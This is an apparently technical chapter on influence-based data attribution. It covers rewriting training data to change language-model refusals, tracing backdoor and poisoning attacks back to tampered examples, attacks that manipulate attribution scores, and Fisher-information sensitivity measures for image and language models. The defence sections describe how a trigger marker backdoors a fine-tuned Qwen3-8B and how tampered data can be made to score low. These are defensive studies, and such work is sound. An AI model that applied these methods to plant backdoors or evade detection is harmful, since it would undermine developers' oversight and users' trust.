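| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting random examples as refusals had little effect, so the result depended on which examples were rewritten and not only on adding 1,600 refusals. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by influence also gave larger and longer-lasting effects than choosing them by loss, gradient length, TRAK or a gradient dot product.

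The first-order estimates help explain why rewriting has a stronger effect than deleting. Deleting z changes the query's loss by about I(z, z')/n, and replacing it with z̃ changes the loss by about [I(z, z') − I(z̃, z')]/n. If the old reply has a score of −1 and the new one has a score of 3, rewriting lowers the loss four times as much as deleting. Luo and colleagues found that the scores of harmful examples changed from negative to positive after rewriting. But the ranking covers only the old replies, so it can't be used to predict how well a particular new reply will work.

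Rewriting also has side effects. On OLMo2-7B, replacing the harmful replies lowered the share of refusals that were justified from 77 to 68 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote replies to make the same model refuse dangerous requests. Rewriting the helpful group raised the model's safety score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88. But on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, its score for answering properly fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting random replies left both scores almost unchanged. Replies written for each question might do less damage than general-purpose refusals.

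Ranking examples with a small model may reduce the compute needed. The 1,600 most helpful examples for OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B overlapped by 41.5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. When Luo and colleagues used the small model's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples still generally had much larger effects than rewriting random ones. The retraining ran on eight H200 GPUs.

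### How data cleaning goes wrong

**Automatic deletion removes hard examples.** In Koh and Liang's set of dogs and fish, one training image contains both animals. The classifier gave that image's label a probability of 77 percent, the lowest in the training set, and the next lowest was 90 percent. An image like this ranks near the top of any list based on loss or influence, but it may be necessary for learning the boundary between the classes. If a developer deletes such examples automatically, accuracy on easy test cases stays the same or improves while accuracy on borderline cases falls. An early sign of this problem is that reviewers agree with many of the flagged labels. The remedy is to have a person inspect every example before deleting it, and to report test accuracy separately for difficult cases.

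**Deleting high-scoring examples can make minority groups rarer.** Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in each of three tabular datasets without changing any labels. Examples in the rare class had higher self-influence on average than ordinary ones, and the trained models classified almost none of them correctly. On the two-class dataset, self-influence identified the rare examples well, so deleting the highest-scoring examples would have removed much of the rare class. On the other two datasets, the final scores didn't distinguish the rare examples, but scores from the first pass over the data were much better at it.

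A developer can detect this problem by comparing each group's share of the flagged examples with its share of the dataset, then checking a sample of each group's flagged labels to see how many are wrong. If 5 percent of the patients in a dataset are children but 30 percent of the flagged records are theirs, either the labels for children are unusually bad or the model has seen too few children. Checking the sample shows which explanation is right, and in the second case the developer should collect more data on children.

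**Consistent errors can go unnoticed.** Myrtakis and colleagues also added images from one category of another dataset, such as clothing among handwritten digits, and labelled them all as one existing class. The models learned to give these images that label with 100 percent accuracy, and none of the four rankings separated them from the normal data. Training loss, cross-validated confidence and self-influence can also look normal when one annotator always confuses two diseases, or when someone deliberately adds mislabelled examples, because the model can learn each wrong label from the other examples with the same error.

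Systematic labelling errors become visible only when the model is tested on independently labelled data, where it makes confident mistakes concentrated on one pair of classes or one data source. Scoring training examples by their influence on those mistakes can then identify the ones responsible. A simpler precaution is to have a second person relabel a random sample from each annotator or supplier, including examples with low influence scores.

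## Tracing a wrong prediction to tampered training data

Some training data is wrong because someone altered it on purpose. In a targeted attack, a contributor changes a few training examples so that the model fails on chosen inputs while its overall accuracy looks normal. The attack may target one particular input or, in a backdoor attack, any input that carries a certain mark. An ordinary test set probably won't reveal the attack because it is unlikely to contain the chosen inputs.

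In an early demonstration, Koh and Liang altered the training data of their dog and fish classifier separately for each test image. Barely visible changes to one training image flipped 57 percent of the correct predictions, and changes to two flipped 77 percent. In another test, altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. But the setting was narrow, with only two classes and training that adjusted only the network's top layer. Koh and Liang expected such changes to have less effect in larger training sets. According to Luo and colleagues, 2026 work by Rosser and colleagues reliably changed models' behaviour only in vision, and the effects in language models were weaker.

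Koh and Liang's changes to training images were easier to detect inside the network than in the pixels. Measured in pixels, the changes moved an image by less than 1 percent of the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class. In the network's last feature layer, the shift was about as large as the typical distance in that layer.

### The defence step by step

If a few examples can change a prediction, they must have an unusually strong influence on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, built a defence on this idea:

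1. Take a suspicious prediction as the query, and label it with the model's wrong answer. The tampered examples taught the model that answer, so they count as helpful and have positive scores.
2. Score every training example on this query, using gradients scaled to the same length.
3. Measure how far each score lies above the median, in units of the typical spread, and look for a group far above the rest. With several classes, it helps to compare only training examples that carry the query's label.
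4. Remove the examples above a cutoff and retrain.
5. Check the prediction again. If the model still gives the wrong answer, recompute the scores and repeat, lowering the cutoff if necessary. If the removals exceed a limit set in advance, stop and have a person investigate.

The third step needs measures of centre and spread that the tampered examples can't distort much. Suppose 9,850 clean examples have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 150 tampered ones all score 10. The tampered scores raise the overall standard deviation to 1.57, so they lie only 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use the median and a spread based on the smaller gaps between pairs of scores. The tampered examples then lie about 9.7 times that spread above the median.

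### Why the gradients need normalising

Tampered examples often have very low loss because they share an alteration that is easy to learn, and training on each one helps the model fit the others, as with the ten copies of the mislabelled point (3, 6). An example with low loss has a small gradient, so its ordinary influence score is small, which makes it look unimportant.

In a two-class model, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This factor is 0.001 for a tampered example with p = 0.999 and 0.5 for an ambiguous clean example with p = 0.5. Suppose the tampered example's gradient points in the same direction as the query's, while the clean example's has a cosine of only 0.1 with it. If the two examples are otherwise alike, the clean example's dot product with the query's gradient is still 50 times larger. Scaling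 the gradients to the same length leaves only the cosines, 1 and 0.1, so the tampered example ranks first.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, to which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Models trained without the added images classified new zeros almost at random, while models trained with them always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, so the added images were clearly responsible. Yet influence functions, TracIn and two other standard methods didn't consistently rank any of the 150 among the five most influential examples. After normalisation, the top five were consistently zeros for every method.

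The best version normalises TracInCP, which adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints:

score = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇L(z', θᵢ), ∇L(z, θᵢ)).

Using several checkpoints helps because the tampered examples may have had a high loss only early in training. A variant scales each layer's gradient separately, since layers with large gradients could hide evidence in the others. In one image network, the first and last layers held 0.04 percent of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

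The table shows the results of the full procedure with the normalised score. The model failed on any marked input in the first two rows and on one chosen input in the last two.

| Data | Attack success before removal | Tampered examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, marked recordings | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 points |
| Images, marked | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
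| Text, one chosen input | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Images, one chosen input | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 points |

For the text model, this means removing nearly all of the 50 tampered sentences and about 13 of more than 67,000 clean ones. Attack success on the analysed input fell to zero in every row only because the procedure continues until the prediction changes, so the effect on other marked inputs is a better test. After analysis of one affected recording, attack success on all marked recordings fell from 100 to 4.7 percent. For marked images, it fell from 90.5 to 11.9 percent.

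### Later methods

Tailor and colleagues tested recent methods on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the images tampered. Each affected query had 50 responsible training images, and the researchers counted how many of these each method ranked in its top 50. Without normalisation, a gradient dot product and TRAK found about 1 percent, no better than chance, and EK-FAC found 6 percent. EK-FAC often ranked one tampered image near the top but missed most of the others. The paper's own uncertainty-based score found all 50, but plain embedding similarity found 98.5 percent, so it makes sense to try that first.

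*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one affected test image. It gives the image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, then recomputes the influence scores of the training images with EK-FAC. These changes break the link between the test image and the tampered training images, so the scores of the tampered images fall under almost every change, while those of clean images show no consistent pattern. The method flags training images whose scores fall sharply nearly every time.

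In six tests of three kinds of tampering on two image datasets, retraining without the flagged images always brought attack success below 5 percent. Flagging images with plain EK-FAC scores achieved this in three of the tests. However, only 2 to 37 percent of the flagged images had been tampered with. In one test on CIFAR-10, the method found all 500 tampered images but also flagged about 3,300 clean ones. Such a list can be good enough for retraining, but a flag is not enough evidence to accuse the image's contributor of tampering.

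Stopping an attack doesn't always require finding most of the tampered examples. In another CIFAR-10 test, *Delta-Influence* found only 19 percent of them, but retraining without the flagged images ended the attack. When the researchers instead removed the 81 percent it had missed, the attack still succeeded every time. The first removal also included about 2,800 clean images, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but it shows why the recheck matters more than the detection rate.

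The most relevant test on a language model comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 paired a marker in one context with a wrong answer, and another 500 paired the same marker in a different context with the right answer. The model learned the difference and gave the wrong answer to 80.9 percent of the questions meant to trigger one.

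The result depended on how the researchers measured the query's behaviour. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if all the tampered examples come first and about 0.1 for a random order. TracIn scored 0.48 when the query was the loss averaged over the whole response, and 0.87 when it was the model's raw score for the wrong answer. Most of the words in a response are ordinary explanation, so averaging over them weakens the signal from the answer. Removing the top 10 percent of examples by the better ranking cut the attack's success rate to 5.3 percent, almost the same as the 5.0 percent from removing only the 500 tampered examples. A single gradient product, TRAK and a fourth method, LESS, found few tampered examples with any measure, and removing the examples they selected left the attack almost unchanged.

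Li and colleagues didn't test Hammoudeh and Lowd's normalised score, so their experiment doesn't show whether normalisation would have made the weaker methods work. TracIn worked without it when the query was well chosen. Embedding similarity was less reliable here than on images. Its average precision was 0.49 but varied widely between training runs, and it flagged the harmless marked questions about twice as often as random selection did. On Llama 3.1, however, it did better than every gradient method, with 0.63 against TracIn's 0.46.

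Removal worked much better here than in Luo and colleagues' experiments on abstention, where deleting influential examples had weak and inconsistent effects. This is probably because the wrong answers came only from the 500 tampered examples, whereas many parts of the training data can lead a model to decline questions.

### When contributors can manipulate the scores

Influence scores are less trustworthy when the people who supply the data gain from changing the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which several participants keep their data private and send only model updates to a central server. The server estimates how much each participant contributed, for example to divide payments. One participant could substantially raise its own score and change honest participants' scores, lowering most of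 them. The model's accuracy stayed the same, and checks for unusual updates did not catch the manipulation.

These scores measure a participant's whole contribution, not the effect of one example on one prediction. But earlier work found similar weaknesses in scores for individual examples. Outliers tend to score as influential, and in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used this to inflate payments based on the scores by 185 to 643 percent. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that influence functions themselves can be systematically manipulated.

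Someone who tampers with data could likewise try to keep the altered examples' scores low. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on the images aimed at one chosen input, the case where their defence was weakest. When the attack also minimised an estimate of the normalised score, average precision fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This is encouraging, but they tested one kind of attack, and another might hide the altered examples better.

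If contributors aren't trusted, influence scores shouldn't be used to decide who gets paid or to establish who did or didn't tamper with the data. Retraining without the suspected examples gives some protection against mistakes, because the bad prediction will usually remain if those examples weren't responsible. But this requires access to the examples, which the server never has in the distributed setting. At most, it can exclude a whole participant and retrain.

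### When tracing fails

**Many weak alterations** can have the same total effect as a few strong ones and be harder to detect. Suppose 50 tampered examples each score 10 units above the median. If 1,000 examples have the same total influence, each scores only 0.5 units above it. About 31 percent of clean examples score at least that high if their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect their method to struggle when tampered examples make up a large share of the data, such as 10 percent, because they are then too common to be outliers. *Delta-Influence*, which looks for changes in scores, still found at least 99 percent of the tampered images in two tests with that share.

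**When there is no suspicious prediction** to start from, Hammoudeh and Lowd scan many predictions and rank them by how far their highest influence scores stand out. The ranking was almost perfect in three of their four settings, and in the fourth it put the affected image first about three times out of four. But a scan can find only the inputs it includes, and a backdoor's mark may not appear in any input until the attacker uses it.

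Starting from a known tampered training example is not a reliable substitute. When *Delta-Influence* used one as its query on CIFAR-100, it found 84 percent of the tampered images and the attack stopped working, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8 percent and the attack still always succeeded. Having several affected test inputs is more useful. For one kind of tampering on a set of larger photographs, using five instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were tampered from 49 to 67 percent.

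**A clean example can be influential because it is unusual.** The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data dominated the scores for one wrong prediction, though nobody had falsified their records. Hammoudeh and Lowd reduce such false alarms by ranking predictions on, say, the tenth-highest score instead of the highest, so one or two unusual examples aren't enough to flag a prediction. But this makes an attack with fewer than ten examples much harder to detect.

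A larger group of influential examples can be legitimate too. *Small edits, large models* (2026) found that 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers measurably changed how language models behaved on the edited topics. Removing such text might change a prediction just as removing tampered text would, so the change doesn't prove an attack. Comparing the flagged examples with trusted original copies can show whether anyone altered them, even when the changes to an image's pixels are too small to see.

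## Measuring sensitivity to a changed input

Someone who can't tamper with a model's training data may still be able to alter its inputs. Local sensitivity measures describe how fast an output f changes as the input changes. For a classifier, f is usually the cross-entropy loss −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability the model gives to class y. This class is normally the true label for training data and the model's predicted class for new inputs, whose labels are unknown.

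### The Jacobian norm

The simplest measure is the Jacobian norm, the length of the gradient of f with respect to the input. Computing it takes one backward pass. If the norm is 0.2, a very small step of length s in the direction that changes f most changes it by 0.2s.

The length of a step depends on the units of the input. Suppose someone rescales image pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 and divides the network's first-layer weights by 255 to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, but the Jacobian norm becomes 255 times smaller.

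Rescaling pixel values doesn't affect the ranking of images by gradient norm if all the images use the same scale, because every norm changes by the same factor. But when the entries of an input have different units, changing one of the units can change the ranking. Suppose a model uses a patient's age in years and income in thousands of dollars, and the gradients for two patients are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4). The norms are 0.32 and 0.41, so the second patient's prediction looks more sensitive. If income is in dollars instead, the second entry of each gradient is 1,000 times smaller. The norms become 0.30 and 0.10, and the first patient's prediction looks more sensitive.

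Shu and Zhu wanted to compare quantities that have no natural common unit, such as an input and the parameters, or the weights of a convolution and the scaling factors of a normalisation layer. They point out that Cook's local influence also depends on the units.

### Distance in predicted probabilities

Shu and Zhu's local influence measure, FI, gets rid of the units by judging the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the predicted probabilities. Let ω be a list of p numbers added to the input, to the parameters or to some part of either. For each of the K classes, let g_c be the gradient of log P(c) with respect to ω, written as a row. The matrix

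G = Σ P(c) g_cᵀ g_c

is the Fisher information matrix of the predictions for this one input. A small perturbation h has squared length hᵀGh, which equals the sum over classes of (change in P(c))²/P(c). Half of this approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, use the same matrix to measure distances between the internal representations of language and vision models.

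FI is the largest squared change in f per unit of squared length:

FI = max over h of (∇f h)² / (hᵀGh).

For example, suppose a two-class model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, and a small perturbation lowers it to 0.89. The squared length is 0.01²/0.9 + 0.01²/0.1 = 0.00111. The change in −log P is about 0.01/0.9, whose square is 0.000123, so the ratio is 0.111. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.49 instead, both squares are 0.0004 and the ratio is 1.

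The maximum has a closed form. Some directions leave all the probabilities unchanged, so their length is zero. If f depends only on the probabilities, it doesn't change in those directions either, and one can ignore them. This also means that ∇f can be written as aᵀG for some vector a. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (aᵀGh)² ≤ (aᵀGa)(hᵀGh), with equality when h = a. The maximum is therefore aᵀGa, or

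FI = ∇f G⁺ ∇fᵀ.

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which inverts G in the directions where G is nonzero and gives zero in the others. G often has no ordinary inverse because the probabilities must add up to one, which leaves G at most K − 1 nonzero directions, and p is usually much larger than K − 1.

### Computing FI

One never needs to form G, which has p × p entries. A much smaller p × K matrix is enough:

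1. Compute the gradient of log P(c) with respect to ω for each class. This takes K backward passes.
2. Multiply each gradient by √P(c) and use the results as the columns of a matrix L, so that G = LLᵀ.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of L and discard the singular values that are no larger than rounding error. This leaves directions u₁, …, uᵣ with singular values σ₁, …, σᵣ.
4. Compute ∇f. If f is −log P(y), this is the gradient for class y from the first step with its sign reversed.
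5. Add up the squares of ∇f·uᵢ/σᵢ. The total is FI.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and ten possible classes, so L has 30,720 entries and G would have 9.4 million. For a perturbation of all 20 million parameters in a network, L has 200 million entries and G would have 4 × 10¹⁴. Shu and Zhu have published code for their experiments.

A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and the first step would need a backward pass for each one. *Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the tokens that matter for the task, such as the four answer letters in a multiple-choice question. Tanvir and Zhong instead keep the most probable tokens. They note that the resulting error depends on how large the omitted tokens' gradients are, as well as on how probable those tokens are.

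Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under any diffeomorphism of ω (a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse). In the example with two patients, switching to dollars makes one entry of the gradient 1,000 times smaller, but it also shrinks the corresponding entries of G, so the factors cancel. The theorem covers cases where G has no inverse, which earlier work on this kind of measure did not.

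### How FI relates to confidence

For many perturbations, FI depends on nothing but the model's confidence. Shu and Zhu don't derive this relation, but it follows from their definition. Let s_c be the rate at which log P(c) changes as the input moves in some direction. If f is −log P(y), then FI is the largest possible value of

s_y² / Σ P(c) s_c².

Because the probabilities add up to one, Σ P(c) s_c is zero. For a given s_y, the denominator is smallest when all the other classes have the same rate, −P(y)s_y/(1 − P(y)). In other words, the other probabilities all grow in proportion as P(y) falls. The denominator is then P(y)s_y²/(1 − P(y)), so

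FI ≤ (1 − P(y))/P(y).

FI equals this bound if the perturbation can move all the logits independently, apart from a common shift. (Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.) The bound is 0.111 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1 at a confidence of 0.5.

A perturbation needs only K − 1 independent effects on the logits to reach the bound. The table shows when that is likely.

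| What can change | Numbers that can change | Independent effects needed | FI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 9 | Equal to the bound in practice |
| One pixel of a CIFAR-10 image | 3 | 9 | Usually below the bound |
| One pixel of an MNIST digit | 1 | 9 | Usually below the bound |
| One colour pixel, four possible answers | 3 | 3 | Equal to the bound if the three colour channels have independent effects |
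| One weight, four possible answers | 1 | 3 | Usually below the bound |
| Anything, two classes | Any number | 1 | Equal to the bound, or zero if the change has no effect |

Computing FI for a whole input therefore takes K backward passes, but P(y) gives the same ranking without any. When y is the true label, FI equals e^L − 1, where L here is the cross-entropy loss on the example, so ranking training examples by FI is the same as ranking them by loss.

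FI can add information when fewer numbers can change, as with a single pixel. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the bound for the first class is 0.43. The table shows the FI of four grey pixels.

| Pixel | Effect of a small change | FI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moves probability from the first class to the other two, in the ratio 2 to 1 | 0.43 |
| B | The same as A, but 1,000 times more slowly | 0.43 |
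| C | Moves probability from the first class to the second only | 0.32 |
| D | Moves probability between the second and third classes | 0 |

FI correctly shows that pixel D doesn't affect the first class, which the Jacobian norm would also show. But FI gives A and B the same value, although masking A would probably change the prediction far more than masking B. The invariance theorem guarantees that the values are equal, since B is the same as A in different units. The pixel with the highest FI also isn't necessarily the one that changes the answer soonest. If these effects continued at the same rates, changing pixel C would change the answer once the first class had lost 0.25 of its probability, while changing pixel A would do so only after a loss of 0.30.

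### Experiments on image classifiers

Shu and Zhu trained two image networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In the first experiment, they allowed every pixel to change and computed the FI of each training image for its true label. They display the five images with the highest FI for each network and dataset, and most of these 20 images are hard even for people to recognise. For DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, several training images had an FI above 10. By the formula above, the network gave the true labels of these images a probability below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

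They also tested whether FI could find outliers they had added to the MNIST training images. Each outlier was an image of two overlapping digits from different classes, labelled at random as one of the two. They added 2,700 of these to the 54,000 training images, trained the networks for another 50 epochs, and ranked all the images by FI and by the Jacobian norm. The two measures had almost identical ROC curves, which plot the share of outliers found against the share of normal images wrongly flagged. FI did clearly better on precision, the share of flagged images that are outliers.

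These two results are compatible because normal images outnumber the outliers 20 to 1. Suppose one ranking flags 2,000 outliers and no normal images, and another flags the same outliers and 500 normal images. The second wrongly flags less than 1 percent of the normal images, but its precision is only 80 percent.

FI ranks whole training images in the same order as the loss, so this experiment shows that high loss was a more precise sign of an outlier than a large input gradient. The result supports a very simple baseline, ranking images by loss, rather than the geometry behind FI.

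In another experiment, Shu and Zhu compared training and test images from CIFAR-10, using the predicted class for y. The table gives the percentiles of FI for each set and, in brackets, the confidence implied by the formula.

| Percentile | ResNet50, training | ResNet50, test | DenseNet121, training | DenseNet121, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.0029 (99.7%) | 0.031 (97.0%) | 0.0001 (99.99%) | 0.0018 (99.8%) |
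| 90th | 0.023 (97.8%) | 0.343 (74.5%) | 0.0018 (99.8%) | 0.097 (91.2%) |
| 95th | 0.064 (94.0%) | 0.678 (59.6%) | 0.0078 (99.2%) | 0.352 (74.0%) |
| 99th | 0.316 (76.0%) | 1.215 (45.1%) | 0.099 (91.0%) | 0.951 (51.3%) |
| Highest | 2.160 (31.6%) | 3.579 (21.8%) | 2.533 (28.3%) | 2.215 (31.1%) |

Test images had higher FI values than training images for both networks, and DenseNet121 generally had lower values than ResNet50. Shu and Zhu recommend choosing a network with low and similar FI on both sets. They prefer DenseNet121, which was also more accurate on the test set (91.2 percent against 88.7 percent).

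Lower FI is weak evidence that a network is harder to fool, because overconfidence can also lower FI. Doubling all of a network's logits changes neither its answers nor which alterations to an image would reverse them. But with two classes, it raises a confidence of 0.9 to 0.988 and lowers FI from 1/9 to 1/81. Overconfidence may have lowered FI here too, since both networks were overconfident, DenseNet121 more so. The full set of published percentiles implies that DenseNet121's average predicted chance of error on the test images was at most 4.5 percent, while its actual error rate was 8.8 percent. For ResNet50 the figures are at most 9.4 percent and 11.3 percent.

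Shu and Zhu next perturbed all the parameters instead of the image. The pattern of FI values across the training images was very similar, and they concluded that DenseNet121 is generally less sensitive to changes in its parameters too. But both kinds of perturbation have far more than the nine independent effects needed, so both should give (1 − P(y))/P(y) for every image. The match therefore follows from the definition of FI and isn't further evidence about the networks.

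The same reasoning applies to the paper's comparison of layers. One layer's FI can't exceed the whole network's, because the perturbations of the whole network include those of the layer. The paper's plots agree with this. A layer with thousands of weights can also have enough independent effects to reach the bound by itself, and then FI doesn't distinguish it from other layers.

The last experiment computed FI for single pixels and for squares of up to 7 × 7 pixels. The areas with high values were mostly in or around the object, and they grew with the size of the square. Some growth is inevitable because a larger square includes all the perturbations of the smaller squares inside it. On MNIST, a 3 × 3 square has nine grey values, enough to reach the bound wherever their effects are independent. Differences between squares of that size or larger may therefore depend on how small a singular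 value the code treats as zero. The single-pixel maps don't have this problem. On two test images, slightly altering the pixel with the highest value changed ResNet50's prediction significantly. These were selected examples, and Shu and Zhu did not test whether pixels chosen by the Jacobian norm would have a similar effect.

### Language and vision-language models

Dai and colleagues applied FI to language models and vision-language models (which answer questions about images) with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. For one vision-language model, computing FI for every pixel of an image took 0.38 seconds, twice as long as computing the Jacobian norm.

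**Masked pixels.** The first test masked the ten pixels with the highest FI in each image and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It compared FI with random selection, the Jacobian norm and a saliency map, which combines the gradients of all the classes but sets many of the results to zero. The table averages accuracy over four kinds of question, and a lower figure means that masking the chosen pixels reduced accuracy more.

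| Model | No masking | Random | Saliency map | Jacobian norm | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 73% | 73% | 70% | 69% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93% | 92% | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93% | 93% | 79% | 78% | 76% |

FI did much better than the other measures on Qwen-VL, the oldest of the three models. On the two newer models, it beat the Jacobian norm by 1 to 3 percentage points on each kind of question. The paper gives no error bars, and its accuracies without masking are identical for the 3B and 7B models on all four kinds of question, which may be a copying error.

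In the preprint, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the masked areas as patches rather than pixels. They also include a fifth kind of question, comparing attributes, which the published version omits. On these questions, masking the areas chosen by the Jacobian norm lowered Qwen-VL's accuracy from 56 to 43 percent, slightly more than masking those chosen by FI, which lowered it to 46 percent.

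The preprint also gives FI values for the pixels of one image, a diagram of an ocean food web. Qwen-VL had to answer which animal or plant in the diagram is a decomposer. It gave "bat star", the correct answer, a probability of 0.72 and "kelp" 0.28. FI was between 0 and 1 in the background and up to 4.9 around the bat star and the kelp. After the researchers masked the ten areas with the highest FI, the probabilities were 0.43 for "bat star" and 0.57 for "kelp", making "kelp" the more probable answer.

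These values can't be FI as the paper defines it, with the four answers as the classes. At a confidence of 0.72, FI can be at most 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, and an FI of 4.9 would require a confidence below 0.17. The preprint doesn't mention rescaling. The researchers may have rescaled the values for display or computed the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, where the answer's share could be much lower. The published version leaves out both the 4.9 and the 0.72. Without an explanation of the scale, the map can only be used to rank the pixels.

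The definition of FI alone doesn't explain why the highest-ranked pixels were so damaging for Qwen-VL. A colour pixel has three channels, and the probabilities of four answers can change in only three independent ways because they sum to one. In exact arithmetic, every pixel whose channels have independent effects should therefore have the same FI, so the map in this example should be nearly uniform at 0.39. Rounding, or the cutoff for small singular values, may lower the scores of pixels with weak effects. The ranking would then depend partly on the size of the gradient, as the Jacobian norm does.

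Dai and colleagues also used this image to study prompts. Asking the model to consider every detail raised the FI values, while asking it to focus on the main entities and ignore noise lowered them. A prompt that makes the model more confident lowers the bound for every pixel, so the shift may reflect the model's confidence more than how it processes the image. With the second prompt, masking the two pixels with the highest FI values still led to a wrong answer.

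**Altered embeddings.** For text, the researchers selected the 0.1 percent of token-embedding dimensions with the highest scores and moved them in the direction that most reduced the probability of the model's answer. The table gives the average accuracy on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Unaltered | Random dimensions | Best other measure | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 29.0% | 28.8% | 24.5% | 24.0% |
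| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.7% | 76.0% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

All the measures were much better than chance at finding sensitive dimensions in the Qwen models, but FI beat the best alternative by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. The Pythia-1B result is hardly informative, because guessing would score 25 percent. The preprint also tested smaller Pythia models, and on the two smallest, changing the dimensions picked by another measure did more damage than changing those picked by FI in three of eight comparisons.

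**Zeroed parameters.** Dai and colleagues then computed FI for individual weights and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. On geography questions, zeroing the top 1 percent of the weights in a Qwen model could push accuracy below random guessing, while zeroing a random 5 percent had little effect. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model, zeroing the top 5 percent left accuracy on four kinds of question 1 to 5 points lower than zeroing the same number of random weights. At 15 percent, the gap was 31 to 43 points.

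The results were less consistent when models wrote replies to instructions. With 6 percent of its weights zeroed, Llama 3 8B won 40 percent of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo if those weights had high FI and 38 percent if they were chosen at random. With 10 percent zeroed, it won none if the weights had high FI and 12 percent if they were chosen at random. For Llama 2 13B, zeroing 10 percent of the weights at random did less damage than zeroing 8 percent, so the random baseline was unstable.

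The parameter tests compared FI only with random selection. A comparison with the Jacobian norm would be especially useful because the size of the gradient cancels out of FI for a single weight, so a weight that barely affects the answer can have the same FI as one that affects it strongly, like pixels A and B above. Weights with no effect score zero, which might account for part of FI's advantage over random selection. Setting a weight to zero is often a large change, whose effect a derivative may not predict.

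FI could be used in model merging, which combines the parameters of two fine-tuned models. Dai and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a medical one and kept the highest-FI weights of each model at their original values. Average accuracy on the two subjects rose from 52.4 to 53.3 percent with simple averaging and from 58.1 to 59.5 percent with the best variant of a more elaborate method. With a third method, it fell from 58.7 to 58.6 percent. They didn't test keeping the same number of randomly chosen weights, so it isn't clear that the small gains came from FI.

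### Measures that keep the size of the effect

FI's invariance is useful for comparing quantities in different units, but it is a drawback for studying adversarial examples. Those depend on how much someone can change the pixels before a person notices, so the units affect whether a change counts as small.

*Geometry matters* (2020) uses the same matrix G but takes its largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest squared change in the predicted probabilities per squared unit of change in the input. This measure keeps the size of the effect and doesn't require choosing f. In a test on 1,000 Yelp reviews, the eigenvalue had a strong linear relationship with the chance that replacing words would change the prediction. Replacing words sharply reduced accuracy on reviews with high eigenvalues but hardly reduced it on reviews with low ones. This is encouraging because replacing a word is a discrete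 change, while the eigenvalue describes only infinitesimal ones.

To see how the measures differ, suppose a two-class logistic model gives two inputs the same confidence of 0.9, but the logit changes ten times as fast around the second input as around the first.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the logit | 1 | 10 |
| Change in the input needed to reverse the answer | 2.20 | 0.22 |
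| FI | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.1 | 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue of G | 0.09 | 9 |

The Jacobian norm and the eigenvalue show that the second input is much easier to attack, but FI does not. However, both measures also shrink when the model is very confident. With a slope of 10 and a confidence of 0.999, the eigenvalue is only 0.10, almost the same as for the first input, although changing the input by 0.69 is enough to reverse the answer.

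A better estimate of how far an input is from a different answer is the gap between the top two logits divided by the length of that gap's gradient. This gives the exact distance in the logistic model and a first-order estimate in a network. It takes one backward pass, and doubling all the logits doesn't change it. If there are many classes, a class other than the runner-up may have a closer decision boundary, so it helps to repeat the calculation for several runners-up. The estimate depends on the units of the input, so the entries need a common scale that reflects which changes count as small.

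## Detecting adversarial inputs

Inputs near a decision boundary are easy to attack, but many normal inputs also lie there, and some attacks push an input far past the boundary. Because distance to the boundary is an unreliable sign of an attack, several detectors instead test whether the training examples that support a prediction also resemble the input.

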